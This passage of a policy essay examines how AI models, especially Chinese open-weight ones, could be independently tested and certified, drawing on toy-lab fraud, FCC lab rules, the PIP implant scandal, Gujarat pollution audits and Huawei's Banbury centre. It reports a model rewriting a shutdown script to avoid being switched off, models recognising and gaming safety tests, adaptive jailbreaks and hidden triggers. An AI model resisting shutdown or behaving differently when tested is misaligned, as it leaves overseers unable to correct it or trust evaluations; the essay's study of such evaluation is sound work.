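Some developers now try to lower such scores. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had deliberately reduced the offensive abilities of its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also describes this version as its most capable open-weight model at that size, about 3 trillion weights. General improvements could outweigh the reduction, so a rule should limit the final score rather than reward the reduction.

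A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. In the lead test, a chemist who fails to dissolve all the plastic will get a reading that is too low. A capability score will also be too low if the model refuses, runs out of time or has the wrong settings. The institutes therefore tested the US models with their outer safeguards switched off. CAISI also reproduces some of a developer's published results to check that it has set the model up properly, much as a chemist runs a reference material. A model could also underperform because it detects that it is being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models increasingly detect tests.

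### Why a comparison is not a certificate

These evaluations compare models with each other, but a certificate requires a fixed threshold. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 12 percent against 1 percent, or 60 percent against 5 percent, and a buyer might accept the first and not the second. The comparison group also changes. In CAISI's report of July 8, the best US model scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench. Just over two weeks later, the leading US models in the Kimi K3 assessment averaged 76.2 percent. A developer could therefore release a more dangerous model every few months, and each one could still be described as "significantly below" the leaders.

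Any fixed limit would also have to apply to domestic models, or it would just be a ban on foreign ones. If a rule allowed no arbitrary code execution in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 would pass and the leading American models would fail. The American developers could reply that they keep the weights on their own servers, watch for misuse and can cut off customers' access. That is a fair argument for a stricter capability limit on open-weight models, whatever country they come from.

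The same argument applies to tests of refusal. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it. CAISI also warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals by altering the weights. A refusal score is useful for a hosted service, where the provider controls the safeguards, but for a downloadable model it shows only how the unmodified version behaves, so a limit on capability matters more.

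Results also have to be repeatable. CAISI's July 8 report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9, but the later assessment gave it 24.4. A gap of about 14 percent would be acceptable for a reference material under the lead procedure, but it is more than three times the stated margin. If the rule set an upper limit of 23, GLM-5.2 would have passed in the first report and failed in the second, even though the weights had not changed. Small choices in the set-up can shift scores. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 percent worse on mathematics when CAISI left out a short instruction that Z.ai recommends. A rule would have to fix the instructions, the software around the model and the computing budget, just as the lead procedure fixes the acid and the temperature. It could also adopt an inconclusive zone around the limit.

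Unlike paint tested for lead, an AI model can be trained on a published benchmark, deliberately or by accident. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026), which included benchmarks that outsiders had not seen, placed it about eight months behind. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent, against 78 percent for the best US model. Training on the test may not explain the whole gap between the two estimates, because DeepSeek also chose which benchmarks to report. For a legal requirement, the practical answer is probably to publish the method and some sample questions, keep the real questions secret and replace them regularly.

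New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, and the pass line has to allow for that. CAISI already uses a technique from school examinations that could help. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer program then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A laboratory can compare a model's ability with a fixed threshold even if the model answered different questions from earlier models, as long as the two sets share some questions or some models answered questions from both. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). The technique assumes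 that each question is equally difficult for every model, which is doubtful if one developer has trained on some of the questions.

### China's numerical pass lines

China already has pass lines, which American evaluations lack. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to assess its security and file the results with the authorities. The current national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but it describes what a satisfactory assessment looks like.

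The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. The provider must build three banks of test questions and draw random samples from them:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
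| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The provider must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96 percent acceptable. An American company that downloads a Chinese model could not repeat this check, because it doesn't have the data.

This is better drafted than anything in US law. It defines what is to be tested, sets minimum sample sizes and gives a numerical threshold. The limit on refusals is particularly sensible, because without it a provider could pass by making the model refuse almost everything. But the provider writes the questions and can adjust the model until it does well on them. The regulators can put their own questions to the model before they approve it, which partly makes up for this weakness.

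The pass lines are also less strict than they look. A model that refuses 285 of 300 forbidden questions just passes, but its true failure rate could be almost 8 percent because the sample is small. None of the three question banks tests whether a model can break into a network, whether planted instructions can hijack it, or whether its code is secure.

A pass under China's standard would be of little use to American importers. The standard applies to a service, which may include keyword filters and other software around the model, but a company that downloads the weights gets only the model. The two countries also want opposite results on political questions. Repeating Beijing's position on Taiwan helps a model's provider pass in China but would count against the model in CAISI's slant test. Countries can accept each other's lead tests because they agree about what lead does to children.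 They may also be able to agree about hacking and insecure code, but a shared test for political content is unlikely.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union usually writes general requirements into law and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume it meets the legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption applies only after the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

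For the AI Act, the Commission gave this job to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and asked for the results by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, covered companies' quality management. At that point, the two bodies aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and the EU postponed them in July 2026.

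iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the committee drafting the standards, shows why the work is slow. The committee could point to an existing international standard for the bodies that would certify high-risk systems. But it listed measurement, and turning definitions into something testable, among the technical challenges. This matches what Kuch and Kirmes found in Germany, where the procedures existed but the measures did not.

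Even finished standards would leave a gap for general-purpose models such as Qwen, because the drafts are for high-risk systems and mostly cover how a company should manage risks, data and records. For general-purpose models, the EU has relied since 2025 on a voluntary code of practice, under which developers of the most powerful models are expected to evaluate them and set their own risk limits. A laboratory could check whether a developer had done so, but the code contains no common numerical limit to test against.

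### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a country did agree on a test and a model passed without a single failure. The result would still leave room for some failures in use, and it is possible to calculate how many. If the model fails in a fraction p of cases, and the tests are independent of each other, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The largest value that remains is the solution of

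(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. Airbnb's assistant has 80,000 conversations a day, so that rate would mean 80 failures a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the laboratory would need 240,000 clean tests. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so with one failure in 3,000 tests, the assistant could still fail up to about 126 times a day.

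Whether this is good enough depends on the type of failure. A company of Airbnb's size could easily tolerate 80 clumsy answers a day, but not 80 leaked passwords. A sensible rule would base the number of tests on how many failures people could tolerate in a given use.

For simple questions, 240,000 tests are feasible, because a computer can ask them and another model can grade the answers. Long tasks cost much more. AISI estimated that one attempt by GLM-5.2 at the simulated network attack cost $46, so 3,000 attempts would cost about $138,000. This is why the published samples are so small. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. It achieved no code execution in 41 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 7 percent. That limit applies only to flaws similar to those in the benchmark, which all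 come from one piece of software.

The rule of three also depends on assumptions that a laboratory can easily violate. If the 3,000 tests are 100 questions, each reworded 30 times, the results may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests. The limit would then be about 3 percent, or 2,400 failures a day. If the grader overlooks one failure in five, the original limit rises from 80 a day to 100. NIST has published guidance arguing that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results, which would at least let readers see such assumptions.

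The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Airbnb could come close by drawing them at random from its past conversations, but a laboratory testing Qwen for every possible buyer has no such collection. Random sampling also wouldn't represent attackers, who choose their inputs deliberately. GLM-5.2 withstood all the public hijacking attacks, but it did not hold out as long as the US models against an automated system that kept searching for better ones. A pass line for hijacking could specify how much effort an attack must take, just as safes are rated by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools. Even that would not cover behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger the testers never try.

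## Choosing and overseeing the laboratory

A clean test result is good evidence only if the laboratory ran the tests and reported what it found, and some laboratories don't. The factory or importer that pays for a test usually wants a pass, and a laboratory that fails too many products can lose their business. Regulators of toys and radio equipment have dealt with this problem for years, and a regulator of AI models would face it too.

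### How a laboratory earns recognition

A toy laboratory first needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. An assessor from an accreditation body visits, watches the staff at work and checks their records. The standard requires competent staff, calibrated equipment, methods that the laboratory has shown to work, and an estimate of the uncertainty in its measurements. The laboratory must also look for and deal with threats to its impartiality, such as a client that provides half its income.

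Accredited laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and compares their results. The usual score is z = (x − X) / σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers normal. If a piece of plastic contains 100 parts per million of lead and σ is 5, a laboratory that reports 112 scores 2.4. A score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and a laboratory that scores beyond 3 has to find out what went wrong. Proficiency tests would suit AI models well, because every laboratory could receive an exact copy of the same file, and the organiser could plant flaws in it to see which laboratories find them.

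The CPSC does not accredit laboratories itself. Its officials said this would have taken too much staff and money, according to *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. Instead, the CPSC relies on accreditation bodies around the world that belong to the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. These bodies reassess each laboratory at least every five years. The laboratory sends the CPSC its accreditation certificate and the list of tests it covers. Two reviewers check these documents, and the agency accepts the laboratory for those tests only. The laboratory must renew this acceptance every two years.

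In September 2025 the CPSC's list had 702 laboratories. Of these, 606 were independent, 59 belonged wholly or partly to governments and 37 were "firewalled", meaning a manufacturer owns or controls the laboratory and uses it to test its own products. The laboratory at a Mattel factory in Foshan, China, closed in July 2024 but stayed on the list until April 2025.

Firewalled and government laboratories must explain how they keep their owners from influencing results. A firewalled laboratory also submits organisational charts, and CPSC staff check the products it has tested for past violations. A committee then makes a recommendation and the commissioners vote, although there has been only one commissioner since August 2025. Under rules like these, CAISI would count as a government laboratory, and a safety team inside Alibaba could apply as a firewalled one.

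### Falsified reports

In January 2026 CPSC (2026) announced that it had dropped four Chinese laboratories:

- **Shenzhen GTT Testing Technology** had falsified test reports and moved its facilities without disclosing it.
- **Dongguan True Safety Testing** had broken testing rules and concealed the suspension of its accreditation.
- **Fujian Berton Testing Service** had also broken testing rules, and concealed that it had lost its accreditation altogether.
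- **Shenzhen HUAK Testing Technology** had passed furniture that later failed independent tip-over tests. The agency also found systemic failures in how it tested infant walkers, bath seats and bassinets.

The CPSC blamed weak oversight in China and a lack of protection for whistleblowers. But in the Dongguan and Fujian cases, the accreditation system had already acted against the laboratory. The CPSC didn't know because it had relied on laboratories to report such actions themselves.

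In a similar case a year earlier, in February 2025, a CPSC official asked China's national accreditation service about another Dongguan laboratory after a tip from Amazon. The service replied three days later that the laboratory was no longer accredited, according to correspondence in CPSC's list of inactive laboratories. A weekly automatic check of CPSC's list of accepted laboratories against the service's list of accredited ones would have caught this at almost no cost, and a regulator of AI laboratories should run such a check from the start.

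The case of Shenzhen LCS Compliance Testing Laboratory is harder to excuse. In June 2021 a Chinese government body penalised it for violations that included issuing false test reports. According to the CPSC list, the American agency suspended its acceptance of the laboratory two and a half years later, in December 2023, and made the decision permanent in March 2024. The agency acted at the same time against the Dongguan branch of Bay Area Compliance Laboratories, which had put another laboratory's address and emblem on about 690 reports over roughly ten years. GAO describes both as independent laboratories, so separating laboratories from manufacturers does not prevent fraud.

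The same problem has arisen in the testing of radio equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires most makers of wireless devices to have them tested by a laboratory it recognises. According to the FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026), 33 product approvals relied on identical reports from SLG-CPC Test Laboratory in Dongguan, often for completely different products. The laboratory admitted that the reports were false and blamed "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures" by its staff. The FCC has begun proceedings to withdraw the laboratory's recognition.

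### How regulators look for bad laboratories

Regulators rarely find such cases on their own. The CPSC opened 21 investigations of laboratories from 2014 to August 2025, and GAO found that 19 of them began with information from outsiders. The agency already records which products break the rules and which laboratories tested them, and these data could help. A 2018 CPSC study found that products tested by certain laboratories had higher violation rates than others. But the agency analyses these data only for firewalled laboratories, not for the other 665. It cited limited resources, but agreed to GAO's recommendation that it develop a process for analysing data on the rest.

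Random rechecks are another way to catch a dishonest laboratory. If a regulator repeats a fraction f of a laboratory's reports, chosen at random, and k of the reports are false, the chance of hitting at least one false report is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

A recheck of 5 percent of reports would have had an 82 percent chance of including at least one of SLG-CPC's 33 reports. Asking the emblem's real owner about 1 percent of reports would almost certainly have uncovered at least one of the 690 with the wrong emblem.

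The formula is less encouraging for AI models, because a laboratory might test only ten of them a year. If one of the ten reports were false, a 5 percent recheck would find it one time in twenty. Repeating a small part of the testing behind every report would work better. Suppose a laboratory ran 1,000 tasks on a model and invented 100 of the results. Repeating a random 5 percent of the tasks would have an over 99 percent chance of including at least one invented result. A single mismatch wouldn't prove fraud, since models can answer the same question differently on different days, but the regulator could then repeat more of the tasks. The laboratory would have to keep every question, answer and setting, as well as the final score, for this to work.

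### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

A laboratory or certifier can also be honest and still miss the hazard. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under the European CE mark. Its certifier, the large German testing company TÜV Rheinland, was a notified body, the European term for an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products before sale. TÜV Rheinland examined the implants' design file and audited PIP's quality management, and found both in order.

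For most of the 2000s, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in the file. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women in dozens of countries had the implants. A French court sent PIP's founder to prison for fraud.

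Courts then had to decide how much checking a certifier owes the public. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to act on any sign that a device might not meet the rules. French appeal courts nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company said it had done its job and that PIP had deceived it. European law now requires notified bodies to carry out surprise audits of the makers of such devices at least once every five years.

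An AI developer could pass the same kind of assessment, because an auditor can confirm that it has a risk policy, a safety team and tidy records without testing the weights it releases. Kuch and Kirmes fall back on this sort of management audit for black-box models. With an open-weight model, though, an assessor doesn't need to make a surprise visit, because it can download the same file as every customer.

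### An experiment with paid auditors

The best evidence on how to keep assessors honest comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Since the 1990s, certain polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different arrangement over two years.

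They left about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under the old rules and changed several things at once for the rest. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements soon afterwards, a step called a back-check. In the second year, auditors under the new rules earned more if their readings were accurate.

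Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so the false reports had been caused by their incentives rather than a lack of skill.

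Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. More honest reporting is of little use unless it leads to changes like this.

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it cannot show which of them were effective. A government that adopted only central payment, for instance, could not use the experiment to predict the result. The effect of the accuracy bonus is also hard to judge, because every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it in the same year.

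Most of the other safeguards have much less evidence behind them. Europe introduced surprise audits in response to PIP, without first trying them on half the manufacturers and comparing the results with the other half. The CPSC's extra paperwork for firewalled laboratories may well help, but the agency has not compared the accuracy of firewalled, government and independent laboratories. Accreditation mostly checks competence, and the Gujarat auditors were already competent.

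The Gujarat result also may not carry over to AI models. An engineer who measures a chimney's emissions twice can expect roughly the same answer, but CAISI published two different scores for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, and no one suggests that either was dishonest. A back-check on a model would have to allow for such differences, so a careful laboratory could falsify results within that margin without being caught. Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of competent laboratories, or developers will know in advance which ones to win over.

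### Laboratories under foreign control

The FCC instead looks at who owns a laboratory and where it is. Its rules of May 2025 exclude any laboratory that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. The term covers foreign adversary governments, companies on the FCC's own list of security threats, and those on several other federal lists, including the lists of Chinese military companies. A stake of 10 percent counts as ownership, and laboratories must report any stake of 5 percent or more. By spring 2026, 23 laboratories had lost recognition or failed to obtain it, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026).

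A second proposal, which the FCC adopted for comment on April 30, 2026, would go much further. The agency would stop recognising all laboratories in countries that have no reciprocal testing or trade agreement with the United States, whoever owns them. It also asked about softer measures, such as a longer review, more checks after sale or a $20,000 fee for each device tested in such a country. Most existing fees on the same schedule are $140 or less.

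The change would be large, because laboratories in the United States tested only 3.6 percent of the devices that received FCC approval in 2024, and laboratories in countries with mutual recognition agreements tested another 12.5 percent. Laboratories elsewhere tested the remaining 84 percent or so.

The FCC has reasonable grounds for caring where a laboratory is. A laboratory sees confidential designs before a product's launch and could pass them to a competitor. American officials can compel a laboratory in Ohio to answer questions, but the FCC complains that some foreign companies have used the treaty on serving legal papers abroad to avoid answering for violations. Accreditors don't consider national security. These arguments mainly concern secrecy and enforcement, though, and the FCC offers little evidence that foreign ownership makes test results less accurate. A separate investigation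 uncovered SLG-CPC's copied reports. A rule about location would not have stopped PIP either, since the manufacturer was French and the certifier was German.

For AI models, an ownership rule would exclude some of the organisations with the most experience of Chinese models. At least two of the 23 laboratories belonged to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute that also runs safety benchmarks for AI. The secrecy argument is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone can already download the weights.

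### Mutual recognition

Under a mutual recognition agreement, two governments accept each other's assessments. Usually the exporting country's authority picks laboratories that are competent to test against the importing country's rules, and the importing country accepts their results. A German laboratory can test a radio against American limits, for example, so the manufacturer doesn't have to ship it to the United States for a second test. The two countries don't need identical rules. Some agreements cover only test data, while others also cover the final approval.

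The FCC takes part in eight such agreements, including those with the European Union, Japan, Israel, Mexico and the United Kingdom. Each lets the United States challenge a foreign certification body's competence and withdraw its recognition. World Trade Organization rules also require members to accept foreign results whenever possible, as long as they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give equivalent assurance. Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU to do the work of notified bodies.

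The system for toys is looser. The CPSC accepts Chinese laboratories because recognised accreditors have accredited them, without a treaty that obliges China to report problems. In the Shenzhen LCS case, Chinese authorities caught the false reports before the Americans did, but the penalty took years to affect the laboratory's standing in the United States. An agreement for AI models would need a duty to report any penalty, suspension or withdrawal within days.

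It would also need a counterpart in China. The most obvious candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents several Chinese research institutions abroad and acts as China's equivalent of institutes such as UK AISI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and says that AI safety became a potential policy priority in China "though secondary to accelerating economic growth". Several Western governments arguably also put economic growth ahead of AI safety.

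### What DeepSeek now offers an importer

Chinese developers have begun to produce safety assessments that an importer might use. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes it as China's first such policy written specifically for open-weight releases. DeepSeek will place each model in one of three tiers for each hazard:

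- **L1** is for a model that poses less risk than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights under its standard procedures.
- **L2** is for a model that matches or passes the strongest open-weight model but remains below the leading closed models. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to certain red lines, apply safeguards, test it without external filters, consider a phased release and get approval from an internal ethics committee.
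- **L3** is for a model that matches or passes the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its analysis shows a documented margin of safety.

The test without filters is the most valuable part for importers, because the filters on DeepSeek's website do not come with the downloaded file. A result from the website would make the version that an American company runs look safer than it is. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek will also publish a model card with every release. The card will confirm that an assessment took place, summarise the results, including those of outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release.

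The tiers have the same weakness as CAISI's comparisons. They depend on what other developers have released, so they don't give an importer a fixed level of safety. Suppose DeepSeek used ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 scored about 32 and the leading American models about 76. A DeepSeek model that scored 50 would be in L2 and would need the committee's approval. If anyone then published the weights of a model that scored 51, another DeepSeek model that scored 50 would be in L1. DeepSeek could answer that the second model adds little danger if criminals can already download a better one, which is a sensible way to decide whether to release a single model.

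This is also a first-party assessment. The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal and other teams, and it invites outside experts when necessary (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that release them, much as a firewalled toy laboratory must be independent of the factory. Unlike the laboratory, which must prove its independence to the CPSC, DeepSeek doesn't have to prove this to anyone. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full safety analyses, so foreign users may still need their own tests.

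### Concordia AI's evaluation

A week before it published the policy, DeepSeek received an outside assessment it had commissioned from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the August version of DeepSeek's main model with the April version and with three models from other developers. DeepSeek and Concordia AI agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings.

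Some of the findings are unflattering, which is mild evidence that the arrangement worked. In Concordia AI's tests, the model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases without filters and 12 percent with them. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. The model often recognised certain standard tests as tests, including the one on shutdown, so Concordia AI advised caution in interpreting those results. It also judged the August version substantially safer than the April one, and less capable of causing harm than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas it examined.

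The contract addresses less of the problem than the Gujarat reforms did. The fee is fixed, so it does not reward a particular finding, but DeepSeek still chose and paid the evaluator, and can choose another next year. A regulator would also want to know about other ties. Concordia AI offers consulting, and it helped write a risk framework from which DeepSeek's policy takes its red-line categories. The international standard for product certifiers bars a certifier from also advising the client on the product's design. None of this suggests that Concordia AI slanted its findings, and few organisations yet have the skill to do such work.

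Anyone who doubts the results can check many of them, because the weights are public. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, had already tested V4 Pro separately and called its built-in safeguards brittle. CAISI has tested the model too. An importing country could therefore treat an exporter-side assessment of an open-weight model as provisional. It would repeat a random sample of the tests on the same weights and add tests for hazards the assessment did not cover, such as insecure code. This would be harder with a hosted model, because the provider controls what the second tester sees.

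### Who could test models today

The government institutes have the best claim to independence from developers, and they can work quickly, as they showed with Kimi K3. But they test only a handful of prominent models, while DoorDash alone made substantial use of 25 families of Chinese models. They also belong to governments that have their own interests. When the commerce secretary uses a CAISI report to warn against foreign AI in general, a Chinese developer can reasonably ask for the safeguards against undue influence that the CPSC requires of government laboratories that test toys.

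Private evaluators could take on more of the work. Besides Concordia AI and FAR.AI, they include Alice and Fangcun AI, two safety firms that tested the Chinese company Tencent's Hy4 model before its release, as Stan reported. Buyers have no official list of which firms are competent at which tests. An accreditor could compile one only after someone had specified the test methods, because accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 covers particular tests, not general expertise.

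Europe has a formal network of assessors in its notified bodies, but the AI Act gives them a small role. Article 43 sets out who assesses what:

| Type of AI system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other listed high-risk uses | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems whose provider follows the harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
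| Biometric systems whose provider does not follow them, or for which none exist | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

HarrowRank, the invented hiring tool, would need no outside test in Germany even after the high-risk rules start to apply. Harrow Software alone would assess it and sign for it. If the harmonised standards are still missing when the rules start to apply, makers of biometric systems will have to go to a notified body, which could overwhelm the few notified bodies that are ready. If a biometric system is for the police or immigration authorities, a market surveillance authority does any outside assessment instead.

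Notified bodies don't assess general-purpose models such as Qwen. The EU's AI Office may evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the voluntary code of practice, developers of the most powerful models are also expected to use outside evaluators in many cases. The qualifications for this work remain unsettled, and in 2026 the AI Office selected 20 organisations, including Concordia AI, for a workshop on how competent and independent such evaluators should be.

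### Should outside assessment be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory assessment can point out that developers leave things out when they test themselves. V4 Pro, for example, looked much stronger in DeepSeek's own figures than in CAISI's. Voluntary outside tests are better, but a developer can still choose which model to submit, when, and to whom, so buyers learn less about developers that have more to hide. As with toys, a careless company may also damage the reputation of careful ones.

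A compulsory scheme could also stop deployers from waiting for each other to pay for a shared test. Suppose a test of a base model costs $200,000 and a regulator wants 25 model families tested, with a fifth of the work repeated as a back-check. The total would be $6 million, or $6,000 each if 1,000 companies that deploy the models paid equal shares, far less than the cost of a single test. The regulator could hold the money and assign the laboratories at random, as in Gujarat.

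Opponents reply that the tests are not good enough to justify making them compulsory, and that a certificate based on poor tests can do harm. Women who chose PIP implants had some reason to trust the CE mark. A company that might have watched a model closely could relax once it had a certificate. Compulsion can even make laboratories worse, because it creates customers who want a certificate and don't care about the results, and audits in Gujarat were compulsory for a long time before they became honest.

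Delay is also a serious objection. The August version of V4 Pro was safer than the April version, but Concordia AI did not publish its assessment until late November. If American companies had needed to wait for it before switching, they would have spent three more months on the less safe model. A faster check for new versions of a model that has already passed would reduce the harm, but it would also give developers an easy way to avoid the full test.

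Much of the disagreement depends on whether a second laboratory can repeat the test. If it can, a regulator can catch false reports, and the case for compulsion is fairly strong. Tests of hacking ability and of flaws in code come closest today, so a compulsory scheme could start with those for widely used base models. The regulator would choose the laboratories and repeat part of their work. Methods for testing manipulation or loss of control are still changing, and the model may recognise the test. Legally requiring a pass on these tests would mostly reward developers for finding a lenient assessor. Public money would do more good paying several laboratories to test the same model for these risks and publish where they disagree.

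## Getting enough access to examine the model

Even an honest laboratory can test only what it can access. A toy laboratory needs only a few toys and doesn't have to know how the factory mixed the paint. Testers can miss much more in software if they see only how it behaves, so Britain spent a decade trying a more intrusive kind of inspection on network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Those inspections are the closest precedent for examining a foreign AI model.

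### Huawei's centre in Banbury

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work upgrading BT's network, and it later supplied most of the country's large phone companies. The government wanted assurance that the equipment did not endanger national security. Under a 2010 agreement, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that November. Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid all its costs, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015), but the centre's first duty was to GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

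In 2013 a parliamentary committee questioned whether an evaluation centre staffed by Huawei employees could be independent and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff instead. Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, accepted in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) that the arrangement looked like a conflict of interest, but argued that it was the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone outside the company.

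Darroch recommended closer supervision, and an oversight board began work in early 2014. Ciaran Martin of GCHQ chaired it. He later ran the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that protects British networks. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and civil servants and phone companies held other seats. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle any dispute. GCHQ also took the lead in choosing senior staff, and everyone at the centre needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers.

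Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering in the centre. Its first audit found that Huawei's British managers had set the staff's bonuses without consulting the centre's managers, so the board had the centre's managers review later bonuses.

### Matching the code to the equipment

The staff grew from 25 in 2014 to 38 in 2018. They had Huawei's equipment, its source code (the instructions that programmers write) and access to its engineers. In a product evaluation, they examined one piece of equipment by itself, largely with automated tools. In a solution evaluation, they rebuilt part of a phone company's network, using that company's real settings where possible, and looked for ways to attack it. They completed 39 product evaluations and three solution evaluations in 2018.

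When HCSEC's staff found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could withhold the details from Huawei until British networks had protected themselves, as they did in 2019.

Network equipment runs binaries, which are files of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. Binaries are very hard for people to read. To show that the code in Banbury was the code in British networks, the staff had to build their own binary from the source code and compare it with Huawei's. They called a match "binary equivalence". The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* described this as "a very challenging requirement".

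By 2017 the board knew that Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code, and that Huawei's engineers could not reliably build the same binary twice. Huawei then sent all the code again, three months ahead of the deadline, and the staff noticed that every new package contained more code than the old one, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*. After much work, the two sides built one product repeatably, but no British phone company could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have.

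The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes the causes. Huawei built its software on virtual machines that still contained leftovers from earlier builds. Many of its tools were long out of date, and some could produce different binaries from the same source code. One 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. In a later release Huawei cut the complete copies to six, but the software still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

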